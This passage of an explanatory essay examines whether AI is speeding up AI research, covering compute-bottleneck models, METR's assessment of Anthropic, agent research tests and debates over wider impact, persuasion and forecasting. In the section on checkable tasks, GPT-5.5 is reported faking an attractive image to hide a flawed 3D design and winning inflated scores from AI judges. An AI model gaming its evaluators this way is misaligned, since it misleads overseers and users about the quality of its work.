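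How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can take the place of another. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power, perhaps because better researchers choose better experiments or learn more from small ones. If σ is below 1, each input needs the other. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what explosive growth requires in each case when the amount of hardware is fixed:

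- If σ is above 1, the condition is still φ + λ > 1.
- If σ is exactly 1, it becomes φ + (1 − γ)λ > 1, where γ is the weight of computing power in research. The more research depends on computing, the harder the condition is to meet.
- If σ is below 1, it becomes φ > 1.

In the last case, the supply of computing power caps total research effort, however many AI researchers there are. Growth could then explode only if φ were above 1, in which case a fixed number of human researchers could have caused an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider a φ above 1 fairly implausible, and the evidence from other industries supports them.

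To estimate σ, they collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared how much computing power each company used per employee with the price of computing relative to wages. In their baseline model, σ was 2.58, so computing power and labour were good substitutes. Their second model replaced computing power with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models, and σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

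The two models lead to opposite interpretations of the same spending. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies devoted a growing share of their spending to it. If the input is raw computing power, companies were substituting cheaper computing for labor. But the largest models were growing so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. If the input is experiments, companies were spending a growing share on something that had become more expensive, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

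Neither result is reliable enough to settle the dispute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for the computing power used in research, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing power used to train released models. They based this on one report about OpenAI in 2024. The assumption keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be "badly wrong" as a result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that final training runs used only 10 percent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development that year. The exact fraction would not matter if it had stayed the same for a decade, but there is little reason to think it did.

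Eth and Davidson reply that better algorithms have historically made training runs and experiments more efficient as well, so AI researchers could keep speeding up their own experiments on the same chips despite the bottleneck. This works if they can learn what they need from experiments of a fixed size, but not if useful experiments must be nearly as large as the largest training run. Companies use more efficient algorithms to train better models with all their chips, so the number of full-sized experiments they can run stays the same. AI researchers could also ease the bottleneck by becoming better than people at predicting the results of large experiments from small ones.

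Computing power may also limit the value of ideas that researchers have already found. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Hans Gundlach and others, who estimate that algorithmic progress has made training about 2.5 times as efficient each year for the largest models, but only 1.5 times for small ones. If new methods pay off mainly at larger scales, a company that stopped adding chips would get less and less from better algorithms. But the difference may also have arisen because researchers expected to have more computing power and so looked for methods suited to large scales. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for and found different methods.

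### A calculation for 2026

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, tried to work out whether the loop is already strong enough. They ask about "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training computing power. Their condition is that three quantities, multiplied together, exceed 1:

1. the returns to research, r;
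2. the percentage by which research effort rises when AI capability rises by 1 percent;
3. the percentage by which capability rises when software efficiency rises by 1 percent.

The product measures how large a further gain results when one gain passes once through the loop. For runaway growth, a 1 percent gain in efficiency has to produce enough extra capability, and then enough extra research, to yield a further gain of more than 1 percent.

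They use a value of about 1 for r, because software efficiency has roughly tripled each year while staff numbers and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Based on the past relationship between ECI scores and computing power, tripling efficiency should add about seven points. The acceleration then sustains itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 percent, because at that rate seven points roughly triple research effort, which triples efficiency again.

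The actual figure seems to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that AI had made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9 percent per point. Meeting the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold improvement. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not currently strong enough to sustain an acceleration, but that it appears to be getting stronger and could soon pass the threshold.

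The numbers behind this verdict are weak and could be wrong in either direction. The fourfold figure is self-reported and very likely too high. It also describes people's own tasks, and total research effort would have risen by less because research needs computing power as well as labour. But the 9 percent figure is an average over a period in which AI went from giving little help to giving a lot, so the most recent data points probably deserve more weight than the earlier ones.

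The value of r is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that software efficiency triples each year, but they also list Anson Ho's estimate that it rises tenfold a year when all stages of development are counted. Ho's figure would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 percent, below the observed 9 percent. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would lower r and raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation is evidence that nobody has yet demonstrated a self-sustaining acceleration, but it is weaker evidence that none is under way.

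It also holds computing power fixed. In practice, better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips, and this economic loop could push the total above 1 even if the software loop alone stayed below 1. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower.

Even if the loop passed the threshold, the acceleration might be brief. If AI could improve only one of two processes that each account for half the cost of training, total efficiency could at most double. Some processes are also close to a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses 50 percent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient.

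### What the infinity means

Ord is not sure that anyone who works on these models believes capability will become infinite. The equation can still be useful until growth nears some limit, just as exponential growth describes bacteria well until they run out of food.

Some measures can reach infinity without anything strange happening. If a machine becomes perfectly reliable at a set of tasks, the average time between its failures is infinite, yet its success rate has only risen to 100 percent. The machine may still be bad at other tasks.

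A limit on the generation time would probably take effect early for software efficiency. Ord points out that some loops take decades, such as developing a new way to manufacture chips, while designing a better training method takes months. An AI system can take only seconds to rewrite the program through which it uses its tools, but this improves only a small part of the system and soon stops helping.

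If each round of improvement in the table's fastest case takes at least three months and at most doubles efficiency, the hyperbolic curve fits for a little over a year, until A is about 5.5. After that, A grows exponentially, doubling every three months. The three-month minimum removes the singularity but delays a thousandfold gain in A by only about a year, from just under two years after the start to about three.

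Software must also have some limit beyond which it can't improve on a given set of chips. How much r matters depends on how many doublings are possible before that limit. The next table shows how long each of the three cases takes to reach different limits, assuming no minimum generation time.

| Limit on A | Doublings | φ + λ = 0.5 | φ + λ = 1.0 | φ + λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 | 4.3 years | 2.3 years | 1.4 years |
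| 1,000 | 10 | 61 years | 6.9 years | 1.9 years |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 1,998 years | 13.8 years | 2.0 years |

If software can become only ten times as efficient, the fastest and slowest cases are about three years apart, and even hyperbolic growth ends after a modest gain. If a millionfold improvement is possible, the fastest case takes two years and the slowest takes two thousand.

In Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to estimate how large the gain would be. They assume that AI has fully automated AI research, and their model includes the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would fit more than three years of recent AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they would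 fit in more than ten years of progress. These gains would be large but finite. Ord likewise notes that AI could make research dangerously fast just by speeding it up tenfold, which would fit a decade of human-only progress into each year without changing the shape of the curve.

The distance to the limits is one of the least certain numbers in Davidson and Houlden's model. In an online discussion of the paper, one of them said the estimates came from asking various people how far efficiency could improve beyond the human brain's, and called the results "especially speculative". He agreed that it was fair to ask for a much wider range, which would put more probability on very large explosions.

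## How far AI already speeds up AI research

People who say that AI is accelerating its own development may mean that AI helps with research, that this help has sped up AI progress, or that the speedup sustains itself. AI can help researchers without speeding up progress, for example if they only end up waiting longer for experiments. Progress can also speed up and then settle at the new pace rather than keep accelerating. Each claim therefore needs its own evidence, and most of the existing evidence comes from one company, Anthropic.

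### Code, surveys and the work that Claude leads

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's shared codebase. According to The Decoder, the share was in the low single digits before Anthropic launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic's leaders put the share above 90 percent if scripts and experimental code count.

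This figure shows who writes the code, but it is weak evidence of how much faster the work gets done. If an engineer used to spend an hour writing a program and now spends an hour instructing Claude and checking its work, Claude's share of the code rises from 0 to 100 percent, but the program still takes an hour.

The volume of code is a little more informative. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, though the company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, argues that if a line of code is worth as much now as it was before 2025, every standard economic model implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Some of his colleagues disagree. His assumption is a strong one, because an agent may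 write more lines than a person would to do the same job.

In March 2026, 130 Anthropic employees reported a median fourfold gain with Claude Mythos Preview, then the company's most capable model, though Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, people using the best internal model reported an average gain of about twelvefold, double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

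People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up AI research. In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which software developers took 19 percent longer to finish tasks when they used AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent). METR (2026) thinks developers probably work faster with AI now than they did then, but its follow-up trial is only very weak evidence of how much faster. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once. METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claims about automated research.

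In September, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, which measures how much responsibility AI takes on. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people oversee it. By August 2026, 26 percent of the measured work had reached AL4, up from less than 1 percent in February. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90 percent of the work, but no measured area had reached full autonomy.

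The index's rise from under 1 percent to 26 percent in six months is better evidence than the share of code, because leading a task includes deciding how to do it. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method for such ratings and that using AI to evaluate AI's work carries risks. The index also does not measure speed. If the slowest parts of a project still need people, handing a quarter of the tasks to AI may save much less than a quarter of the time.

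AI does a large part of the work at Anthropic, and most of its researchers believe it makes them much faster. Finding out whether the models are also improving faster requires comparing them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR did this between 12 August and 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November. Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of past efficiency gains, internal surveys and documents, and about 15 interviews with key staff. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

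METR measured progress with the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so METR says that Anthropic made roughly two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a contributor to the forum LessWrong who redrew the chart, gives the later trend as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before October 2025.

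METR is less certain overall than the interval suggests. It thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. Most staff on the project share this view, though they disagreed about parts of the evidence. The estimate covers only "well-specified tasks", and METR is less sure what has happened to broader and vaguer ones.

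Anthropic's technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. METR had scores for three such models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October.

The blogger Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump no longer explains Anthropic's scores once these unreleased models are included. Based on the public models alone, the scores could have jumped once, with the release of Mythos, and otherwise followed the old trend. Such a jump could have come from training a larger model, without research having become faster.

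However, a line that combines a jump with a steeper slope still matches the scores quite well. dprkay fitted one that jumps at Mythos and then rises 1.63 times as fast as before. If that line is right, part of the extra year of progress was a gain that Anthropic can't expect to repeat every year, and the lasting speed-up is smaller than METR's headline figure. The later period has too few models to decide between the two lines.

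METR gives two more reasons why it might be overestimating the speed-up. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. The AECI also focuses on tasks whose answers a computer can check. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) stresses that developers now train models on such tasks. They have a model make many attempts and reward those that reach a correct answer, which makes similar attempts more likely. Scores on checkable tasks could therefore rise faster than models' ability to choose a research question or judge an ambiguous result.

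METR might also be underestimating the speed-up. Some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world impact.

### What Anthropic removed

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the published version of a report that was about 100 pages long before Anthropic redacted it. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal.

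Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) printed in full. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and could show other companies how to go faster. That concern is reasonable, but it means outsiders can't examine most of the evidence about what caused the change or what might stop it. They can still examine the chart of AECI scores and argue about where to draw the lines, as dprkay did.

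METR's independence is also in question. Salvaggio describes the report as "commissioned by Anthropic", which was about to go public and hoped for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Anthropic did invite the assessment, but Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

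In its August risk report, as Benzinga (2026) summarised it, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. The company had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests were too easy to measure further gains. After reading the public report and a private version, METR concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

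Later assessments may be easier to check. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees access to its systems similar to what its own risk staff have. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, they can publish without prior approval, and the company may redact only limited categories such as customer data and some details of how its models are built. McCandlish also promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its speed of progress and of where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not describing its official position, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

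### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

Even if Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast as before, AI may not be the reason. METR is confident in ruling out one other obvious explanation, faster growth in computing power. Anthropic kept using more of it for training, but the rate of growth did not increase.

METR's best guess, which it considers very uncertain, is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If 80 percent of the rise from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, Anthropic would have reached about 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI made it about 1.6 times as fast as that. This 1.6-fold gain is far below the twelvefold gain that staff reported. Both could be roughly true, since a researcher who finishes her own tasks many times faster still has to wait for experiments, colleagues and computing power. METR treats the staff figures as very weak evidence because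 they come from quick polls on the company's Slack in which people estimated their own output.

The 80 percent figure applies to October 2026. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

A change in training may be one of those other causes. Epoch AI found that the industry's top score on its index began to rise 90 percent faster in April 2024, at about the time that companies introduced reasoning models, which are language models trained by trial and error to work through a problem at length before they answer. After METR's report came out, nostalgebraist looked at each company's trend separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The 2024 acceleration was almost entirely OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no similar acceleration until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly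 doubled. No one credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents weren't good enough in 2024. So nostalgebraist questions whether Anthropic's speed-up needs a different explanation, since it could come from the same change in training, made a year or so later.

This is the best alternative explanation available, and the public data can't rule it out. It fits METR's own view of late 2025. It fits less well with METR's claim that AI now accounts for most of the difference, but most of METR's grounds for that claim are redacted. A new training method should raise the slope once, after which it stays roughly constant, as OpenAI's did, whereas AI assistance should keep raising the slope as the assistants get better. METR saw signs that some growth rates have risen further, but a year of scores is too short to confirm it.

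Estimates from people outside the companies had been lower. Before Anthropic announced Mythos, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at both OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.4 times at the start of 2026 and 1.6 times a little later. Engineering is only part of research, so overall progress would have sped up less. Zvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. The team's expectation makes the report slightly more credible, since its staff were not looking to confirm what they already believed.

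### What agents achieve without people

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, and much less through work it does entirely alone. There were some signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" to mean an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says it hasn't reached this point. OpenAI is aiming for an AI researcher by March 2028.

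METR tested how well AI agents do research on their own by giving six models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers in the contest have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two since May 2024. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the apparent gains from two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, turned out to be random noise. GPT-5.5 produced a real speed-up of about 1 percent, and Claude Opus 4.8 one of about 1.5 percent.

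METR then compared the cost of improvements made by AI and by people. From interviews with two leading contributors, it estimated that a person needs about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each further 1 percent improvement. It calls the budget at which an AI and a person would achieve the same improvement the "expenditure horizon". The AI is better value only below this budget. The best model's horizon was about $3,300, so agents could compete with people on small improvements but fell behind on larger ones. The estimate of the human cost is very uncertain. The volunteers had also found 78 improvements before the agents started, so few easy ones were left. This made the test harder but more relevant, because leading AI companies are in the same situation.

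Unlike the speedrun, much research has no fixed goal or clock. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on questions from two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had to design the experiments, run them and interpret the results. They did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors judged the research and rejected both results. In discussing the study, Salvaggio points to the agents' poor choice of hypotheses, their limited use of feedback, and their failure to start again when an approach had plainly failed.

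Two papers are a small sample, and Anthropic has since trained stronger models, but the pattern matches what its staff told METR. Agents can take over the engineering, while people still decide what is worth trying and when to give up. A large speed-up is possible, but the time people need for those decisions limits it.

Salvaggio thinks removing the people would make matters worse. He compares a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone next to its own loudspeaker, which turns any sound into a howl. Many copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to converge on the same ideas, and an automatic grader rewards them for doing so. He argues that a self-improving system would need a source of variety and a way to change its measure of success. This argument applies to AI that works alone on gradable tasks. It is much weaker against the acceleration METR measured, because Anthropic's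 researchers could supply new ideas and change direction.

### Whether the speed-up sustains itself

METR's figure of 1.9 doesn't show whether the loop could sustain itself with a fixed supply of chips and people, because Anthropic kept adding computing power throughout. The figure also comes from comparing two periods, which can show that the second was faster but not whether the pace was still rising within it.

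METR found no sign that algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments would be a significant bottleneck to progress over the next 12 months, and it infers a significant risk that better models will accelerate progress further. If the finding is right, it weakens the objection that extra AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips, at least for the next year at a company that keeps buying more of them. But METR changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and says it is not confident in its present view. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that view.

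The technology writer Ramez Naam, by contrast, calculates that the loop in which AI helps to improve AI would have to be "roughly 5–10× stronger" to sustain itself (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, 2026). He agrees that AI already contributes to its own improvement, and he expects very rapid progress. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that output rises only modestly even when AI does a large share of the work, and that companies need exponentially more resources to keep up the pace.

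Naam's gap is much wider than the one Cunningham and colleagues calculated, where the loop fell short by less than a factor of two. The difference shows how much these estimates depend on uncertain inputs, and Naam himself asks for better data. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be underestimating it too.

His September statement that there were no signs of runaway acceleration is already out of date. METR has since published scores for Anthropic's unreleased models, which show that progress at one company had become faster. The scores don't refute his main claim, because progress can double in speed and still depend on more chips every year.

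Naam's follow-up in November, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on work inside OpenAI and Google. One measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for the tasks an AI completes at a given success rate. On OpenAI's real research tasks, the horizon for 80 percent success grew far more slowly between June and October than influential forecasts had projected. Naam thinks benchmarks exaggerate progress because they favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, a worry METR also has about the AECI.

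These figures seriously challenge the reading of METR's doubling as a doubling in useful ability, but the two sets of data don't overlap. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it has released nothing as detailed as OpenAI has. His slow-growing horizon describes real work at OpenAI, while METR's fast-growing index describes benchmark scores at Anthropic, so the difference could come from the kind of task, the company, or both.

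## From AI research to every field

Faster AI research is progress in one field, and Musk's claim is true only if the gains reach every other field. The abilities that make a system good at AI research might also make it good at law or surgery. Alternatively, human or AI researchers might use their extra speed to build systems for those fields, but they would need data and feedback from courts and operating theatres.

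Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks too many people assume that once AI can improve itself, other kinds of progress will follow automatically. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote talk at a machine-learning conference, he treats recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence as separate kinds of progress, none of which implies another. An AI could "build its own successor" by generating many small changes to a training program, testing each one automatically and keeping those that worked. That might make models much faster and cheaper. Narayanan doubts it would make them creative, because a computer can measure speed and cost, but nobody knows how to test creativity well.

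### Why training favours checkable tasks

Training by trial and error takes a huge number of attempts, so checking whether each one succeeded has to be quick, inexpensive and hard to game. A computer can run a program against a set of tests in seconds, but nobody can tell whether a business plan was good until the business has traded for a few years, and even then luck may explain the result.

Developers could ask another AI to do the marking, but AI judges are still unreliable. The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of real freelance projects, in which human evaluators compare an AI's work with a professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that when the evaluators tried AI judges instead, the judges scored GPT-5.5 almost three times too high. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of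 a design whose 3D model was flawed. To catch this, a judge had to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect its geometry. A developer who rewarded an AI for pleasing a less careful judge would train it to produce convincing pictures, even when the designs are flawed.

One result is that a system can be superhuman at some tasks and weak at others that humans find easy. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, told NDTV that AI is "already in many ways superintelligent" in mathematics but can still fall short in common sense. He still thinks superintelligence could be only 12 to 18 months away. Today's weaknesses don't rule that out, since the weak areas may be improving too.

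Models also learn from material that no computer has marked, because they begin by learning to predict human writing. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) derives five ways a system trained to imitate people could surpass them. One is averaging. If two people guess a weight of 100 kilograms as 80 and 120, each is wrong by 20, but their average is exactly right. Another is specialisation. People tend to write about what they know, so a model can learn chemistry from chemists and tax law from tax lawyers, and end up knowing more than any one of them.

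Averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. If nearly every expert shares a mistake, a model that imitates them will probably share it too. To correct it, the model would need some other source of evidence, such as an experiment.

### Wang's argument

Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argued in a post on 22 November 2026 that intelligence is no longer what holds AI back, according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’*. A mathematician at Anthropic had just claimed to have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with Claude's help. Wang treated the proof as settled, though mathematicians were still checking it.

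Wang calls the Riemann hypothesis perhaps the most intellectually demanding problem people have ever devised, harder than the hardest problems in nearly every other field. He argues that if AI can help solve it, AI must be intelligent enough for those fields too. *Superintelligence is arriving* (Raj, 2026) quotes his conclusion that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation". "Plumbing" means connecting a model to the tools and data it needs. Wang expects AI to become the greatest contributor to progress in almost every field once developers close these gaps.

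As a precedent, he also cites OpenAI's o3 model, which in December 2024 began to excel at the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. BusinessToday's *'Superintelligence is...'* reports his argument that the exam's hardest problems demanded more sheer intellect than everyday work in engineering or business. Models still couldn't do that work because they lacked know-how and couldn't act over many steps. Developers spent the next two years supplying both, and models became very good at coding and cybersecurity.

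The precedent is a good reason not to assume that such gaps take decades to close. But coding and cybersecurity resemble competition mathematics in that a computer can check the result, such as whether a program passes its tests or an attempted break-in succeeds. Wang's two examples show how quickly developers can add know-how under those conditions, but they are much weaker evidence about teaching or diplomacy.

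The argument also assumes that difficulty lies on a single scale, so that a system that can solve the hardest problem can solve all the easier ones. Chess is very hard for people, and computers have beaten the best players for decades, but those programs could only play chess. Language models are far more general than chess programs, so the analogy is imperfect. Still, a nurse calming a frightened patient uses different skills from a mathematician working on number theory.

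Wang includes AI research among the fields that need less intellect than the Riemann hypothesis. But in the NeurIPS test, agents showed poor research judgment. The agents ran on an older model than the one behind the claimed proof, so the newer one may do better. If it doesn't, Wang will have to count research judgment as "know-how", which would then include much of what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

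### Experiments, tacit knowledge and institutions

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor could accept many of the gaps Wang lists and still reject his conclusion. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They restate their thesis in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, arguing that many limits on AI lie outside the system, so AI can't remove them by improving its own design.

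Medicine is Narayanan and Kapoor's clearest case. Narayanan points out that the hard part of developing a treatment is the clinical trials, which often need thousands of patients and take 10 to 15 years. A more intelligent system could pick drugs that are less likely to fail, so that a larger share of trials led to cures. But it would still have to wait five years to learn a drug's five-year effects, unless it could simulate the human body well enough to replace the trial, and building such a simulation would take a great deal of data from real patients. Societies also limit experiments on people, for good reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor think they should continue to.

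Much of a profession's knowledge is tacit, meaning that people can use it but haven't written it down. The newsletter Turing Post traces this idea to the scholar Michael Polanyi and connects it with ASI-Bench, a recent benchmark of 60 research projects from 11 sciences. Models receive either the full procedure, only the name of the method, or only the goal and the data. Their scores collapsed without the written procedure and fell little further when the method's name was also missing, which suggests that they could follow know-how someone had spelled out but were poor at supplying their own.

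Tacit knowledge may be a temporary obstacle. Companies can pay experts to record how they work. An AI that has learned a skill on the job can also pass it to every copy of itself, so only the initial learning would be slow, whereas a human profession has to train every new member from the start. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, a largely sympathetic review of the essay, mentions the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion that Google could one day make a million copies of an AI with the judgment and tacit knowledge of its best engineers.

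Real use also exposes errors that tests miss. Second Thoughts quotes the essay's example of a program that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate when its developer, Epic, tested it, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Failures like this give hospitals good reason to adopt new systems slowly, and laws and liability questions add further delay. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, criticise writers who imagine AGI as a solvent that will simply dissolve human institutions.

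Even one slow task can hold back a whole job. Narayanan divides software engineering into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. He estimates that writing code was only about a third of the work. Even if AI reduced that third to zero, without speeding up the rest, engineers would still need two-thirds of the time and could produce only 50 percent more. In the terms Whitfill and Wu applied to computing power, σ is below 1 here. This limit would no longer apply if AI learned to do the other two-thirds as well, but we can't judge from Narayanan's estimate whether it will.

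Most of this concerns how fast AI will change the world, not how able it is. Narayanan and Kapoor say they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. According to the blog Noahpinion, machines are now smarter than people, and the remaining human advantages tend to disappear almost as soon as anyone identifies them, yet "the world remains much the same". By 2028, an AI might choose cancer treatments better than every oncologist but not have had time to reduce cancer deaths. Whether it had surpassed humans in medicine would depend on whether we judge a field by its practitioners' skill or by its results.

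### Persuasion and forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor also think there are few real-world tasks in which AI can far outperform people, as it does in chess, because in many areas people already perform close to the best that is possible. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

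The persuasion half now looks doubtful. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK to rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100. Each person then discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader and rated their agreement again. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinion, compared with a non-political chat, and how much further AI moved it.

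| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could earn a bonus of up to £1,000. Many of them later spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points.

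AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can deliver. It wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues forced the AI to write at human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. AI might therefore have a smaller lead in spoken conversation, where nobody can take in 300 words at once, but the experiments didn't test that.

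In a further experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after a text conversation. AI raised donations by 21 pence on average, and professional fundraisers by about 7 pence. Donating costs money, but many people want to help children, so it isn't clearly against the donor's own interests. The result therefore doesn't strictly refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but it does undermine their reason for making it, since skilled human persuaders were evidently not close to the limit.

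Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was no longer detectable. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested, and that much real persuasion happens between people who know each other. AI has beaten experts at persuading strangers by text, which is a large part of persuasion but not all of it.

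AI hasn't clearly surpassed the best human forecasters. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* says that AI forecasters have come close to the accuracy of top humans and are improving rapidly. Within a year or two, they should either level off at about the human level, which would suggest that people were already near the limit of what anyone can predict, or go well beyond it. The blog's author, Scott Alexander, gives the second outcome about a 70% chance.

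A study by Goel, Reeves and others provides some evidence for a limit. It found that the prediction markets of 2010 beat simple statistical models by only 3 percent for sports and 6 percent for films. Astral Codex Ten objects that these figures are based on root mean squared error, which can make a large difference in skill look small. If an event has a true probability of 70 percent, a forecast of 60 percent has an expected squared error of 0.22, while the best possible forecast, 70 percent, has 0.21. The best forecast's root mean squared error is only about 2 percent lower. A small gap on this measure is therefore weak evidence that people have little left to gain.

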